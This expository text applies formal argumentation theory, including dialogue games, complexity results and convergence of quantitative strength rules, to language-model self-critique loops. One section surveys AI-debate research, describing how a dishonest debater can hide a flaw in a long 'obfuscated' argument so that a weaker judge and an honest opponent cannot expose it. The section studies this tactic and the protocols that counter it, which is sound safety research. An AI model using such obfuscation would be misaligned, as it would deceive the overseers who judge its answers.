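In the stable game, the questioner may name attackers and may also raise any argument that neither player has mentioned. The defender must then accept either that argument or one of its attackers. Caminada compares this to a television interviewer who has been asking a politician about the banks and suddenly turns to abortion. In the previous section's five-argument graph, which contains the three-cycle c, d, e, the defender can win the preferred game for a without mentioning the cycle. In the stable game, however, the questioner can ask about c, and every answer leads to a contradiction. The drawback is that an unrelated paradox can stop the defender from winning. If a graph contains an isolated three-cycle anywhere, it has no stable extension, and the defender cannot win the stable game even for an argument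 that nothing attacks.

The table shows which claims survive each game when both players choose their moves well.

| Attacks | Claim | Preferred | Grounded | Ideal | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c attacks b, b attacks a | a | wins | wins | wins | wins |
| a and b attack each other | a | wins | loses | loses | wins |
| a attacks b, b attacks c, c attacks a | a | loses | loses | loses | loses |
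| a and b attack each other, both attack c, c attacks d | d | wins | loses | loses | wins |
| a and b attack each other, b attacks c, and c, d, e form a three-cycle | a | wins | loses | loses | loses |
| a attacks itself, a and b attack each other | b | wins | loses | wins | wins |

### What the games cost

The games are short. In the preferred game, a defender who plays from an admissible set with the fewest possible attackers finishes in 2k + 1 moves, where k is the number of attackers. But finding such a set can be hard. Caminada and colleagues prove that even checking whether a given set has the fewest attackers is coNP-complete, so no known method does it quickly on every graph. If the defender plays well, the grounded game takes two moves for each argument it settles: a claim and a concession if the argument is accepted, or an objection and a retraction if it is rejected.

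Older games could take exponentially longer. In the standard grounded game, which Prakken and Sartor introduced in 1997, each discussion follows a single line of attack and counterattack. Winning one line proves little because the questioner might have chosen another attacker, so the defender needs a tree that covers every choice. Caminada describes a family of graphs in which this tree keeps splitting and the same few arguments recur in different branches. By his formula, a graph of 84 arguments in this family needs a tree with more than eight million nodes. His own grounded game settles the same graph in 168 moves, because any point the questioner concedes stays conceded for the rest of the discussion. A self-critique loop could avoid the same repetition by keeping a running list of settled points.

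Deciding who would win takes separate computation, and how much depends on the kind of acceptance. Dvořák and Dunne collect the results in *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity*.

- Membership of the grounded extension takes polynomial time, since a program can apply F until nothing changes. The problem is also P-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems of that kind and probably difficult to speed up by working in parallel. Dvořák (2012), in *Computational Aspects of Abstract Argumentation*, proves the hardness by translating sets of if-then rules into argument graphs.
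- Membership of at least one preferred extension (credulous acceptance) is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed defence, but finding one may take an exponential search.
- Membership of every preferred extension (sceptical acceptance) is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP and generally believed to be harder. A single preferred extension without the argument would settle the matter, but even confirming that a set is a preferred extension is coNP-complete.

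The ideal extension falls between the last two. Computing this whole extension is easier than deciding sceptical acceptance for one argument, a result Dunne finds perhaps surprising in *The Computational Complexity of Ideal Semantics I*.

These are worst cases for large graphs. A set of ten arguments has only 1,024 subsets, all of which a short program could check, so complexity is unlikely to stop a typical self-critique loop from reaching the right verdict on its own graph.

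### When one model plays both sides

The theorems assume a questioner who knows and names every attacking argument. Caminada and Podlaszewski call such an opponent maximally sceptical. Ordinary self-critique, such as the loop of Madaan and colleagues, enforces only some of the rules that this opponent would follow.

Their revision prompt has the model respond to the latest feedback, which roughly matches rule 3 of the preferred game. However, the model can rewrite the draft freely, while the defender in the game stays committed to everything said earlier. This freedom is useful when the model drops a mistaken claim, but the model can also drop a reply from an earlier round and keep the conclusion that the reply defended. The objection is then unanswered again, although it still appears in the record as answered.

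The feedback prompt omits the earlier exchanges, so the critic can waste a round repeating itself and cannot return to an earlier argument that has disappeared from the text. The set-up also allows circular replies, so a model may answer an objection by restating the disputed answer. Even with a perfect critic, then, surviving such a loop would show at most what winning the preferred game shows.

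A prompt could come closer to the grounded game by telling the model to keep a list of conceded points, to start the list only with claims that face no objection, and to reject any reply that relies on a claim outside the list. The model might not follow these instructions. If it did, some questions would stay undecided, as they should in the Nixon case, and a developer who wants an answer every time may not welcome that.

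The more serious gap is that a self-critique loop can stop while attackers remain, whereas the defender wins the game when the questioner *cannot* name another attacker. The proof that a win yields an admissible set relies on the questioner having exhausted the attackers, so it doesn't apply to a loop that stops before then.

In the 91 example, if the questioner never thinks of argument d, the defender wins both the preferred game and the grounded game. A reader of the transcript would see a complete, orderly win and no sign that an attacking argument was missing.

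An omission can also hide a contradiction between arguments already made. Suppose someone remembers a meeting taking place on Wednesday. The questioner objects that the calendar says Monday. The defender replies that an email says Tuesday, so the calendar is wrong. A critic that examines only the latest reply may look for evidence against the email, find only the calendar again, and stop. The defender then "wins" by using an email that says Tuesday to defend a meeting on Wednesday. Caminada uses a graph of this shape to show why rule 2 lets the questioner go back to any earlier claim. The questioner would return to the original claim, cite the email against it, and expose the contradiction.

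A program could remedy this kind of omission with fairly little computation by asking the model, separately for each ordered pair of different arguments, whether the first attacks the second. Ten arguments give 90 such pairs. The model's answers may be wrong, and the check would not find arguments that nobody has written down, but every pair would be examined.

The second phase of the ideal game looks more promising for missing arguments. If the loop makes the model defend the rejected objection b, that 91 is not prime, the model has to answer c, the claim that 7 × 13 is 93. The natural answer is d, which was an unwelcome further objection in the first phase, so the model may be more likely to produce it in the second. This is only an inference from the rules of the game, and the second phase wouldn't help if the model sincerely believed that 7 × 13 was 93.

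### Debate with limited computation

A separate opponent who wants to win has a reason to look for the missing attacker, but may lack the computing power to find it. This problem is central to the theory of AI debate, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses an analogy with complexity theory to show that debate can settle any question in PSPACE, assuming that both debaters play perfectly and the judge can do only polynomial-time checking. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though perhaps only after exponential time. A judge who directly checks a single model's answer and evidence can settle only questions in NP.

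The gain comes from letting the sides alternate. Whether White can force a win in a board game of limited length depends on the full tree of possible games, which may be far too large for anyone to inspect. In a debate, one model plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge only checks who won their single game. The result answers the question because each side would have played a better move if one existed. So a single debate is like a single line of play in the older grounded game, and it proves something only if the loser played well. The theorem leaves open what happens when neither debater can play perfectly, as would be the case for the hardest problems in PSPACE.

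In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater exploits this limit. A larger version of the 91 example illustrates it. Suppose N is the product of two enormous primes, and a dishonest debater claims that N is prime. The debater divides the possible divisors up to the square root of N into a thousand ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no divisor. Exactly one of these sub-claims is false. The honest debater can run a quick test to show that N is not prime, and so knows that the argument has a flaw somewhere. But to point to the flaw, the honest debater would have to find a factor of N, and no efficient way to do that on ordinary computers is publicly known.

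In this example, the judge could also run the quick test, but many questions have no such test. The judge also cannot just believe a debater who says there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about any long, correct argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes how a dishonest debater can use a strategy that takes little computation but requires an honest opponent to solve an intractable problem to win.

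A version of this problem arises in self-critique even without dishonesty. A model may have good reason to doubt a long derivation, perhaps because the result contradicts something well established, but be unable to find the faulty step. A loop that acts only on criticism of particular phrases would leave the derivation unchanged.

In *Scalable AI safety via doubly-efficient debate* (2023), the same three researchers had earlier tried to reduce the computation an honest debater needs. They assumed that the question can be answered by a step-by-step procedure of polynomial length, which may consult human judgement. In the simplest version, one debater writes out the whole procedure, the other points to a step they claim is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the first debater is honest, every step is correct, and if the second is honest, they can find a wrong step by repeating the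 procedure. The researchers proved that an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computation even against an opponent who uses exponentially more, and extended the result to procedures with random steps.

This avoids the obfuscated arguments problem by restricting the questions to those for which the honest debater can carry out the full procedure in steps that people can check. The theorem doesn't apply if a model reaches an answer through a pattern it learned in training but can't spell out.

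The 2025 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues allows for an honest debater who cannot find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, gives each sub-claim a probability and does not have to say which one is false. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. In the example with N, the estimator could give each of the thousand sub-claims a probability of around 99.9% and still hold that N is not prime. A prover who doesn't know the factors has no good way to show that any of these estimates is wrong, and one who does know them gains little, because the estimates for the 999 true sub-claims are off by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

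They prove that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computation as the opponent uses, if certain stability assumptions hold. Roughly, the answer to the main question must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims. The argument from a thousand ranges fails this condition because one false sub-claim ruins it, but a correct proof with a thousand essential steps fails it too. An honest prover needs an argument that would survive small errors in its parts, and some true claims may not have one.

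In an October 2026 follow-up, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li designs a new protocol for the same class of problems, those with sufficiently stable decompositions into sub-problems. It improves on the earlier protocol in several ways. Li also proves that no other protocol for this class can do better on any individual problem if it treats human judgement as a black box, asking for verdicts without looking at how people reach them. The proof connects stability with fractional block sensitivity, a measure of how easily a function's output changes when groups of its inputs change. Improving on the protocol further would require a narrower class of problems or some knowledge of how the judge decides. Nobody has yet shown how many of the questions people ask language models have stable decompositions, so the practical value of these guarantees is still unknown.

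## When numerical argument strengths settle

In the graphs and games so far, every attack is all or nothing, so an accepted objection defeats its target even if the objection is weak. A model reviewing its own answer is more likely to rate some objections strong and others weak. Quantitative argumentation represents this by giving each argument a starting strength between 0 and 1, letting arguments support as well as attack each other, and repeatedly adjusting the strengths. On graphs without cycles, the adjustments always stop. On graphs with cycles they may not, and the adjustment rules with the strongest guarantees of stopping tend to be those that change the strengths least.

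### Two update rules

An argument's starting strength is its credibility before anyone considers its attackers and supporters, which together are called its *parents*. *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs* (Mossakowski and Neuhaus, 2018) splits the usual update rules into two steps. The first combines the parents' current strengths into one number, the aggregate, which is negative when attack outweighs support. The second raises or lowers the argument's strength from its starting value by an amount that depends on the aggregate.

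The DF-QuAD rule, which Rago and colleagues introduced in 2016, computes the aggregate A by multiplication:

A = ∏(1 − strength of each attacker) − ∏(1 − strength of each supporter)

A product over no arguments counts as 1. If the starting strength is w, the new strength is w(1 + A) when A is zero or negative, and w + (1 − w)A when A is positive.

The quadratic energy model instead adds up the supporters' strengths and subtracts the attackers' strengths to get an aggregate E, which h = E²/(1 + E²) turns into a number between 0 and 1. The new strength is w(1 − h) when E is zero or negative, and w + (1 − w)h when E is positive. In *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems*, Potyka (2018) pictures attackers pushing the strength towards 0, supporters pushing it towards 1, and gravity pulling it back to where it started. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation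 and Description Logics* (2026) uses this model in a system for reasoning about debates.

The earlier graph about 91 now has starting strengths of 0.5 for a (91 is prime), 0.8 for b (7 × 13 = 91) and 0.5 for c (7 × 13 = 93). As before, c attacks b, and b attacks a.

| Round | DF-QuAD: a, b, c | Quadratic energy: a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.305, 0.64, 0.5 |
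| 2 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.355, 0.64, 0.5 |

In round 1, DF-QuAD sets a to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1, because b still has its full starting strength. The same round lowers b to 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, so in round 2 a rises to 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3. Neither rule changes the values after that.

We now add d, the observation that 7 × 13 is 70 + 21, with starting strength 0.9. It attacks c and supports b. The final strength of a is then 0.015 under DF-QuAD and 0.289 under quadratic energy. The results differ because a single attacker of full strength reduces its target's strength to 0 under DF-QuAD but only halves it under quadratic energy, where h is 1/2 when E is −1. A final strength is therefore not a probability of being right, and a cut-off chosen for one rule may not make sense for another.

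### Graphs without cycles

Mossakowski and Neuhaus prove that every well-behaved rule settles when the graph has no cycles. An argument without parents keeps its starting strength. Any other argument's strength depends only on its own starting strength and its parents' strengths, so the strengths become final one layer at a time, as the verdicts did under the naive rule N. The number of rounds needed is at most the length of the longest path in the graph, which was two in the first example.

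A run can settle on a wrong result. If the model had assigned a starting strength of 0.9 to the false reply c, the run would have settled just as quickly, but DF-QuAD would have cut the correct objection b to 0.08 and left "91 is prime" at 0.46.

### Contraction

When the graph has a cycle, the strengths may never settle. In the Nixon example, a and b attack each other. If both have starting strength w, DF-QuAD replaces a by w(1 − b) and b by w(1 − a) in each round. With w = 1, both strengths alternate between 1 and 0 forever. When every starting strength is 1 and there are no supports, DF-QuAD follows rule N, which gives an argument strength 1 exactly when all its attackers have strength 0. By the result for N, it settles on such a graph only if the grounded extension is stable.

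If there is any doubt about the two arguments, their strengths settle instead of alternating forever. With w = 0.8, both strengths approach 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44, and their distance from that limit is multiplied by 0.8 each round. With w = 0.99, they take 388 rounds to come within 0.01 of their limit.

The general principle is that strengths settle when updating is a *contraction*, meaning that each round multiplies the distance between any two lists of strengths by at most some λ below 1. The distance is the largest gap on any one argument. There can't be two fixed points, because a round would have to leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together. Each round also changes the strengths by at most λ times as much as the round before, so the strengths converge to the one fixed point from any starting values. After k rounds, every strength is within λᵏ of its limit. Seven rounds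 are enough to bring every strength within 0.01 of its limit when λ = 0.5, and 44 are enough when λ = 0.9.

Contraction makes the result independent of where the run begins, but not of the starting strengths, which enter the formula again in every round. Suppose the two Nixon arguments have starting strengths of 0.8 and 0.6. DF-QuAD takes them to about 0.62 and 0.23 from any initial values, and swapping the starting strengths swaps the result. Under N, a reasoner who began with one of the two views simply kept it. Here the view with the higher initial score wins, and in a self-critique loop the model may have assigned that score itself. (Whether a model's revisions of a text behave like a contraction is a separate, experimental question.)

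### How many parents are too many

In *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation*, Potyka (2018) finds λ by multiplying two numbers. The first is how much the aggregate can change when every parent's strength changes by one unit, which for both rules above is at most the number of parents. The second is how steeply the new strength changes with the aggregate. For quadratic energy this slope never exceeds about 0.65, so λ is below 1 if no argument has more than one parent, but it could reach about 1.3 with two parents.

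Strengths can settle with more parents per argument when the update rule has a smaller slope. The Euler-based rule of Amgoud and Ben-Naim uses the same sum E but sets the new strength to 1 − (1 − w²)/(1 + weᴱ), whose slope is at most 1/4. *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks* (Potyka, 2020) uses the logistic function from neural networks, which has the same maximum slope, and also puts weights on the attacks and supports.

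| Rule | Must settle if | Can fail with |
|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | at most one parent each, starting strengths strictly between 0 and 1 | one parent and starting strengths of 1, or two parents |
| Quadratic energy | at most one parent each | two parents |
| Euler-based | at most four parents each | six parents |
| Logistic | largest weight × most parents below 4 | a product of 4.02 |

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and many graphs that break them still settle. But the limits for the first two rules are restrictive for self-critique, because an answer that faces two objections already has two parents.

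### A graph that never settles

The failure with two parents is easy to check by hand. Mossakowski and Neuhaus use a family of graphs whose smallest member has two arguments, a and b, each of which attacks itself and supports the other. In this example, a starts at 1, b starts at 0, and the model is quadratic energy.

- In round 1, a has an attacker at 1 and a supporter at 0, so E is −1, h is 1/2 and a falls to 0.5. For b, E is +1 and b rises to 0.5.
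- In round 2, attack and support cancel for both arguments, so a returns to its starting strength of 1 and b to 0.
- The strengths are back where they began, and the cycle repeats forever.

Strengths can also fail to settle without extreme starting values. Potyka ran DF-QuAD and quadratic energy on the same graph with starting strengths of 0.9 and 0.1, and both ended up alternating between two states. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) treats the final strength as undefined in such cases.

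Mossakowski and Neuhaus also prove that no well-behaved rule that adds up parents' strengths settles on every graph. They replace a and b with groups of k arguments each. Every argument attacks all members of its own group, including itself, and supports all members of the other, so the net force on each argument grows with k. However gently a rule responds, some choice of k and starting strengths makes the stronger group drop to or below the weaker group's new, higher strength. From then on, the strengths keep overshooting in alternating directions.

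Rapberger, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation*, measured how often argument strengths settle. They generated 1,440 random frameworks in which arguments rest on explicit assumptions, and updated the strengths for up to 5,000 rounds. When they scored the assumptions directly, DF-QuAD settled in at least 90% of cases in every configuration, and quadratic energy settled less often on larger and more complex frameworks. When they first translated the frameworks into ordinary argument graphs, only about 70% of runs settled. Neither rule was safer in every case. On one framework, quadratic energy oscillated while DF-QuAD settled smoothly, and on another, DF-QuAD had still not settled after 5,000 rounds while quadratic energy settled quickly. Random frameworks may not resemble the arguments that a language model writes, so these rates are weak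 evidence of how often a self-critique loop would fail.

### Settling by barely moving

One way to make a rule settle on every graph is to count only each argument's strongest attacker and strongest supporter. The number of parents then no longer matters, and Mossakowski and Neuhaus show that combining this with the Euler-based response always produces a limit. There is some case for ignoring the other parents, since three students who deny a mathematical claim shouldn't outweigh a Fields medallist who asserts it, but doing so has serious drawbacks.

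Potyka calls a rule *open-minded* if enough evidence can push an argument's strength arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. The always-settling rule behaves differently, for example when an argument with starting strength 0.9 has attackers that also have strength 0.9.

| Rule | 1 attacker | 10 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic energy | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Euler-based, all parents | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Euler-based, strongest parents only | 0.86 | 0.86 |

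Even a hundred attackers would not change the last two rows. The Euler-based rule never lowers an argument's strength below the square of its starting value, which is 0.81 here, and the version that always settles never changes an argument's strength by more than 0.25.

Potyka's one-line proof of this bound starts from the fact that an argument with an aggregate of zero stays at its starting strength. If the aggregate never exceeds B in size and the slope of the response never exceeds m, the argument's final strength is at most B × m from its starting strength. For DF-QuAD and for rules that add up parents' strengths, this product is no larger than the λ used in the contraction argument. So if λ is 0.1, two rounds bring every strength within 0.01 of its limit, and no argument can finish more than 0.1 from where it started, whatever the objections are.

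In the extreme case, a rule ignores the aggregate and returns every starting strength unchanged. Its λ is 0 and it settles at once on every graph, but the debate has no effect on the strengths. A developer could produce something similar by telling a model to change its confidence only slightly in response to criticism. The model's convergence would then mean as little as that of the earlier rule that never drops an argument.

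### Smaller steps

Potyka also describes a remedy that preserves open-mindedness. A rule can compute the new strengths and then move only part of the way towards them. If each round goes half the distance in the two-argument graph that never settled, a goes from 1 to 0.75, then 0.775, and approaches 0.772, while b approaches 0.228. These values are also a fixed point of the original rule, but full steps kept overshooting it.

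Half-steps leave the fixed points unchanged because a strength stops moving only when the full update would leave it where it is. Strong evidence can therefore still move an argument's strength far from its starting value over several rounds. Weakening the response to evidence does change the fixed points, because it gives the starting strength more weight relative to the evidence, and more rounds do not make up for this.

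The continuous version of quadratic energy makes the steps infinitely small. In 2018, Potyka knew of no graph on which it failed to settle, but he had a proof of convergence only for special cases. These included cycles made up entirely of supports, where strengths can only rise and cannot pass 1, and cycles made up entirely of attacks.

### New rules in 2026

*Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) begins by criticizing what the older rules ignore. Suppose an argument with starting strength 1 has ten supporters and twelve attackers, all at full strength. Quadratic energy uses only the difference of two and lowers the argument's strength to 0.2, the same result as with two attackers and no supporters. DF-QuAD has the opposite fault, because it can ignore the difference. If one attacker and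 one supporter are at full strength, the aggregate is zero, and adding more attackers doesn't change it.

Their aggregate multiplies the difference between support and attack by the ratio of that difference's size to the total or, in a second version, to the larger side, so a near tie has little effect. One of their new rules converts the starting strength to a scale from −1 to 1, adds the aggregate times a constant γ, limits the sum to that scale, and converts the result back. With γ = 1, the argument with twelve attackers ends at 0.91 in the first version and 0.83 in the second.

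This rule is open-minded but can still oscillate. With γ = 1 on the two-argument graph, it alternates between the same values as quadratic energy. Alfano and colleagues prove that a smoothed form settles if γ is below 2/(3d) in the first version or 1/d in the second, where d is the largest number of parents any argument has. As before, though, a small γ also means that attackers and supporters count for little. In tests with γ = 1 on 3,000 random graphs of 100 to 3,000 arguments, all the new rules settled at least 95% of the time.

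They also state that the smoothed rule settles for every positive γ if each argument belongs to at most one cycle. As stated, this is too strong. Suppose two arguments attack each other, both with starting strength 1, and γ = 3. When both strengths are near 1, the formula moves them to about 0, and when both are near 0, it moves them back to about 1, so they don't settle. With γ = 1, the same pair settles at 2/3. Even on graphs this simple, a guarantee needs some limit on γ.

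### Debates that grow

All these results concern a fixed graph, but a critic keeps adding arguments. In *Safety, Oscillation, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues*, Ganguly, Mendez and Kampik (2026) describe a debate as a sequence of graphs, compute final strengths from scratch for each graph, and compare them with a credibility threshold. They use only graphs without cycles, so that every final strength exists. An argument is *safe* if it meets the threshold in every graph of the sequence, and *live* if it meets the threshold in the last. It *oscillates* if it crosses the threshold at least once. Unlike the oscillation above, this kind happens because new arguments reverse the verdict, even though the update rule settles on every graph.

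The 91 debate, with the starting strengths used earlier, gives these values for the claim that 91 is prime:

| Arguments so far | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a, b | 0.1 | 0.305 |
| a, b, c | 0.3 | 0.355 |
| a, b, c, d | 0.015 | 0.289 |

Under DF-QuAD, the claim's strength crosses the 0.25 threshold three times and ends below it. If the debate had stopped at c, the claim would have been live but not safe. Under quadratic energy with the same threshold, the false claim is safe throughout.

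Ganguly and colleagues prove that a safe argument is always live and never oscillates. A live argument is not always safe, but it is if no new argument ever attacks or supports an old one. That condition rules out criticism of anything already said, so it is of little use for self-critique.

Their fairness properties compare several arguments. For example, a set is *ideally fair* if one member being safe implies that all are. It may be sensible to require this of independent claims that deserve equal scrutiny, but it would be a fault for rival answers to the same question, because a good debate should let one stay credible while the other does not.

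Broader guarantees are difficult because the effect of strengthening an argument can change direction. Ganguly and colleagues give a small graph in which strengthening one argument first raises and then lowers the final strength of a topic argument, because its influence travels along several paths. Checking an answer against the weakest and strongest versions of a possible objection would therefore not show that it is safe against the versions in between.

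## What a fallible critic does over many rounds

When a model criticises its own answer, it can miss a real objection or invent one that has no force. In an argument graph, either mistake can reverse the verdict, and a later round may reverse it back. Across many questions, repeated review moves accuracy towards a level that depends on both kinds of mistake, and this level can be lower than the accuracy of the first drafts.

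### Missed and invented objections

In the 91 graph, the defence rule F accepted a (91 is prime) and c (7 × 13 is 93) and rejected b (91 is 7 × 13). Adding the overlooked objection d (7 × 13 is 70 + 21) reverses all three verdicts, although d attacks only c.

An omission can help or hurt the answer. Suppose the graph is a tree in which every chain of attacks leads to the answer. A missing argument an odd number of attacks away could only have hurt the answer, and one an even number away could only have helped it. A loop that overlooks both objections and replies may therefore reject good answers as well as accept bad ones. Some omissions make no difference. If the model had a second, unanswered reply to b, discovering d would not defeat a, because one surviving reply is enough to defend it.

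An invented objection has the same effect on the graph as a real one. The false reply c is an invented objection to b, and it restored the wrong answer. A critic is especially likely to invent objections if it is told to find a new flaw in every round. Suppose each new argument attacks the one before it, and after d the model writes e, the false claim that 70 + 21 is 81.

| Arguments so far | Grounded extension | "91 is prime" |
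|---|---|---|
| a | {a} | accepted |
| a, b | {b} | rejected |
| a, b, c | {a, c} | accepted |
| a, b, c, d | {b, d} | rejected |
| a, b, c, d, e | {a, c, e} | accepted |

The newest argument is always accepted because nothing attacks it yet, and the verdicts alternate between rejected and accepted from there back to a. The model can keep adding arguments for as long as it can write, without getting any closer to settling the question.

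The stopping rule then determines whether the answer survives. If every round consists of an objection and a reply, the answer is restored at the end of each round, however many there are, but if the loop stops right after an objection, the answer is lost. Allowing the critic to report that it has no further objection removes the pressure to invent one, but it also makes it easy for a critic that has missed d to stop.

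### Possibly and necessarily accepted

Logicians represent doubt about the graph itself with an *incomplete argument graph*, which marks some arguments or attacks as uncertain. Each way of deciding which of the uncertain ones exist gives an ordinary graph, called a *completion*. An argument is *possibly accepted* if it is accepted in at least one completion and *necessarily accepted* if it is accepted in all of them.

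In the 91 example, suppose the model is unsure whether an argument like d exists and whether c defeats b. These two uncertainties give four completions.

| Is d in the graph? | Does c attack b? | Grounded extension | Is a accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | {a, c} | yes |
| no | no | {b, c} | no |
| yes | yes | {b, d} | no |
| yes | no | {b, d} | no |

Both a and b are possibly but not necessarily accepted. Reporting this would be less misleading than reporting the first row alone. However, the model can only mark uncertainties it has identified, so an incomplete graph offers no protection against an objection the model hasn't identified as possible.

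A *probabilistic argument graph* also gives each uncertain part a probability. If d exists with probability 0.3 and the attack from c to b is genuine with probability 0.8, and the two are independent, then a is accepted with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. This is the probability that a survives the arguments, not the probability that 91 is prime, which is zero. Each uncertain part doubles the number of completions, so twenty uncertain parts give more than a million, but a program can estimate the probability from a random sample of completions.

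The same approach gives a rough picture of an open-ended debate. Suppose each argument, including each objection, faces one further objection with probability p. An argument stands unless it faces an objection that itself stands. If an argument stands with probability s when the debate can go k levels deep, it stands with probability 1 − ps when the debate can go k + 1 levels deep. For p = 0.5, the probabilities are 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on, approaching 2/3. For p = 1, where the critic must always object, they alternate between 1 and 0 forever. The alternation dies out if there is any chance of running out of objections. But if true and false answers attract objections at the same rate, they also survive at the same rate, so surviving the debate is no evidence of truth.

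Missing arguments can also produce agreement. Stein, Romeijn and Mäs (2025), in *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?*, simulate groups with two factions whose real interests favour different options. Members pass on arguments one at a time, and each argument reveals something about who would benefit from an option. With full information the factions always disagree, so the group can reach consensus only while some members are wrong about what they prefer. Stein and colleagues built this disagreement into the model, and it concerns preferences rather than facts. But a self-critique loop may likewise settle on an answer because it is missing arguments that would change it.

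### What formal models establish about arguing and truth

Whether debate leads to the truth depends partly on the subject. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contrasts debates about the solution to a system of equations, where it is easy to tell who is right, with debates about immigration policy, where a compelling lie may win through misleading arguments.

The philosopher Gregor Betz studied the general question with simulated debaters in *Debate Dynamics: How Controversy Improves Our Beliefs* (2013), and the subtitle is his answer. Unlike Dung's theory, his theory of dialectical structures represents the internal structure of arguments. *Polarisation, diversity, and dialectical structures* (Kopecky, 2025) describes an argument as a set of premises and a conclusion, and a debater's position as an assignment of true or false to each sentence under discussion. For every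 argument put forward, a debater who accepts all the premises must also accept the conclusion.

The 91 example shows what this can guarantee. Take three sentences:

- **D**: 2, 3 and 5 do not divide 91.
- **F**: 7 × 13 = 91.
- **P**: 91 is prime.

There are eight possible positions on D, F and P. The argument "F, therefore not P" is valid, so it rules out the two positions in which F and P are both true. The correct position, with D and F true and P false, remains. As valid arguments accumulate, the set of permissible positions can only shrink, but it always includes the correct one, because a valid argument never leads from true premises to a false conclusion.

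That guarantee does not ensure that the debaters reach the truth. One of the six remaining positions denies F and holds that 91 is prime, so a debater can be consistent and still wrong. The guarantee also fails once the debaters accept an invalid argument as valid, such as the original answer, "D, therefore P". Accepting it rules out every position in which D is true and P is false, including the correct one. Each of the four remaining positions contains at least one error, and further valid arguments cannot restore the correct one. For a self-critique loop, checking each step may therefore matter more than adding steps.

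In Kopecky's simulations, agents who introduced and responded to arguments under standards of rationality could still polarise. Polarisation was strongest among agents who kept fortifying their own beliefs, and it fell when agents took others' beliefs into account. Two opposed positions can't both be fully correct, so some rational agents in the polarised runs stayed in error or moved further into it.

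Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025) extended Betz's framework to debaters who want to find the truth but also want to avoid changing their minds. Each debater is therefore tempted to leave the work of exploring other views to someone else. When one model writes both sides, no other debater can do that work, so if the model tends not to revise its answer, the other views may go unexplored.

Most of these models restrict which arguments agents can make. Betz later relaxed this restriction in *Natural-Language Multi-Agent Simulations of Argumentative Opinion Dynamics* (2022), where agents running on GPT-2, an early language model, discussed the legalisation of drugs in English. They started from 660 posts from a debating website. When the agents only chose which posts to take into account, biased choices polarised them, as in earlier models. When they also wrote new posts, their characteristics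 as writers dominated the conversation. The study measured the agents' opinions but not whether those opinions were accurate. Still, it is a reason for caution when applying results from models with a fixed set of arguments to a loop that writes its own.

### The accuracy recurrence

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, set the arguments aside and track only whether each answer is right. Two numbers then describe a round of review. The *keep rate* is the chance that a right answer stays right, and the *repair rate* is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. (Their names for these are Confidence Level and Critique Score.)

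An answer is right after a round if it was right and stayed right, or if it was wrong and the round repaired it. So:

next accuracy = accuracy × keep rate + (1 − accuracy) × repair rate

Accuracy stops changing when a round loses as many right answers as it repairs wrong ones, that is, when accuracy × (1 − keep rate) equals (1 − accuracy) × repair rate. Solving for accuracy gives the ceiling:

ceiling = repair rate / (1 − keep rate + repair rate)

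Each round multiplies the distance to the ceiling by the keep rate minus the repair rate, as you can see by subtracting the ceiling from both sides of the recurrence. With a keep rate of 0.95 and a repair rate of 0.15, the ceiling is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75 and the multiplier is 0.8.

| Round | Starting at 0.60 | Starting at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.850 |
| 1 | 0.630 | 0.830 |
| 2 | 0.654 | 0.814 |
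| 3 | 0.673 | 0.801 |
| 4 | 0.689 | 0.791 |
| 5 | 0.701 | 0.783 |
| limit | 0.750 | 0.750 |

Although both models review equally well, repeated review raises the weaker model's accuracy and lowers the stronger one's. The process is a contraction like those in the previous section, so the starting accuracy has no effect on the limit. The stronger model approaches the "ceiling" from above, and its accuracy doesn't fall below it.

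Individual answers keep changing even after accuracy has settled. At an accuracy of 0.75, each round turns 3.75% of all answers from right to wrong and another 3.75% from wrong to right, so accuracy stays the same. A developer who watched only the average would wrongly think the loop had converged.

Missed objections lower the repair rate because they leave wrong answers wrong, and invented objections lower the keep rate because they can turn right answers into wrong ones. Suppose a critic objects to 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and half of the revisions end up wrong whether the original answer was right or wrong. The repair rate is then 0.15 and the keep rate 0.95, as in the table.

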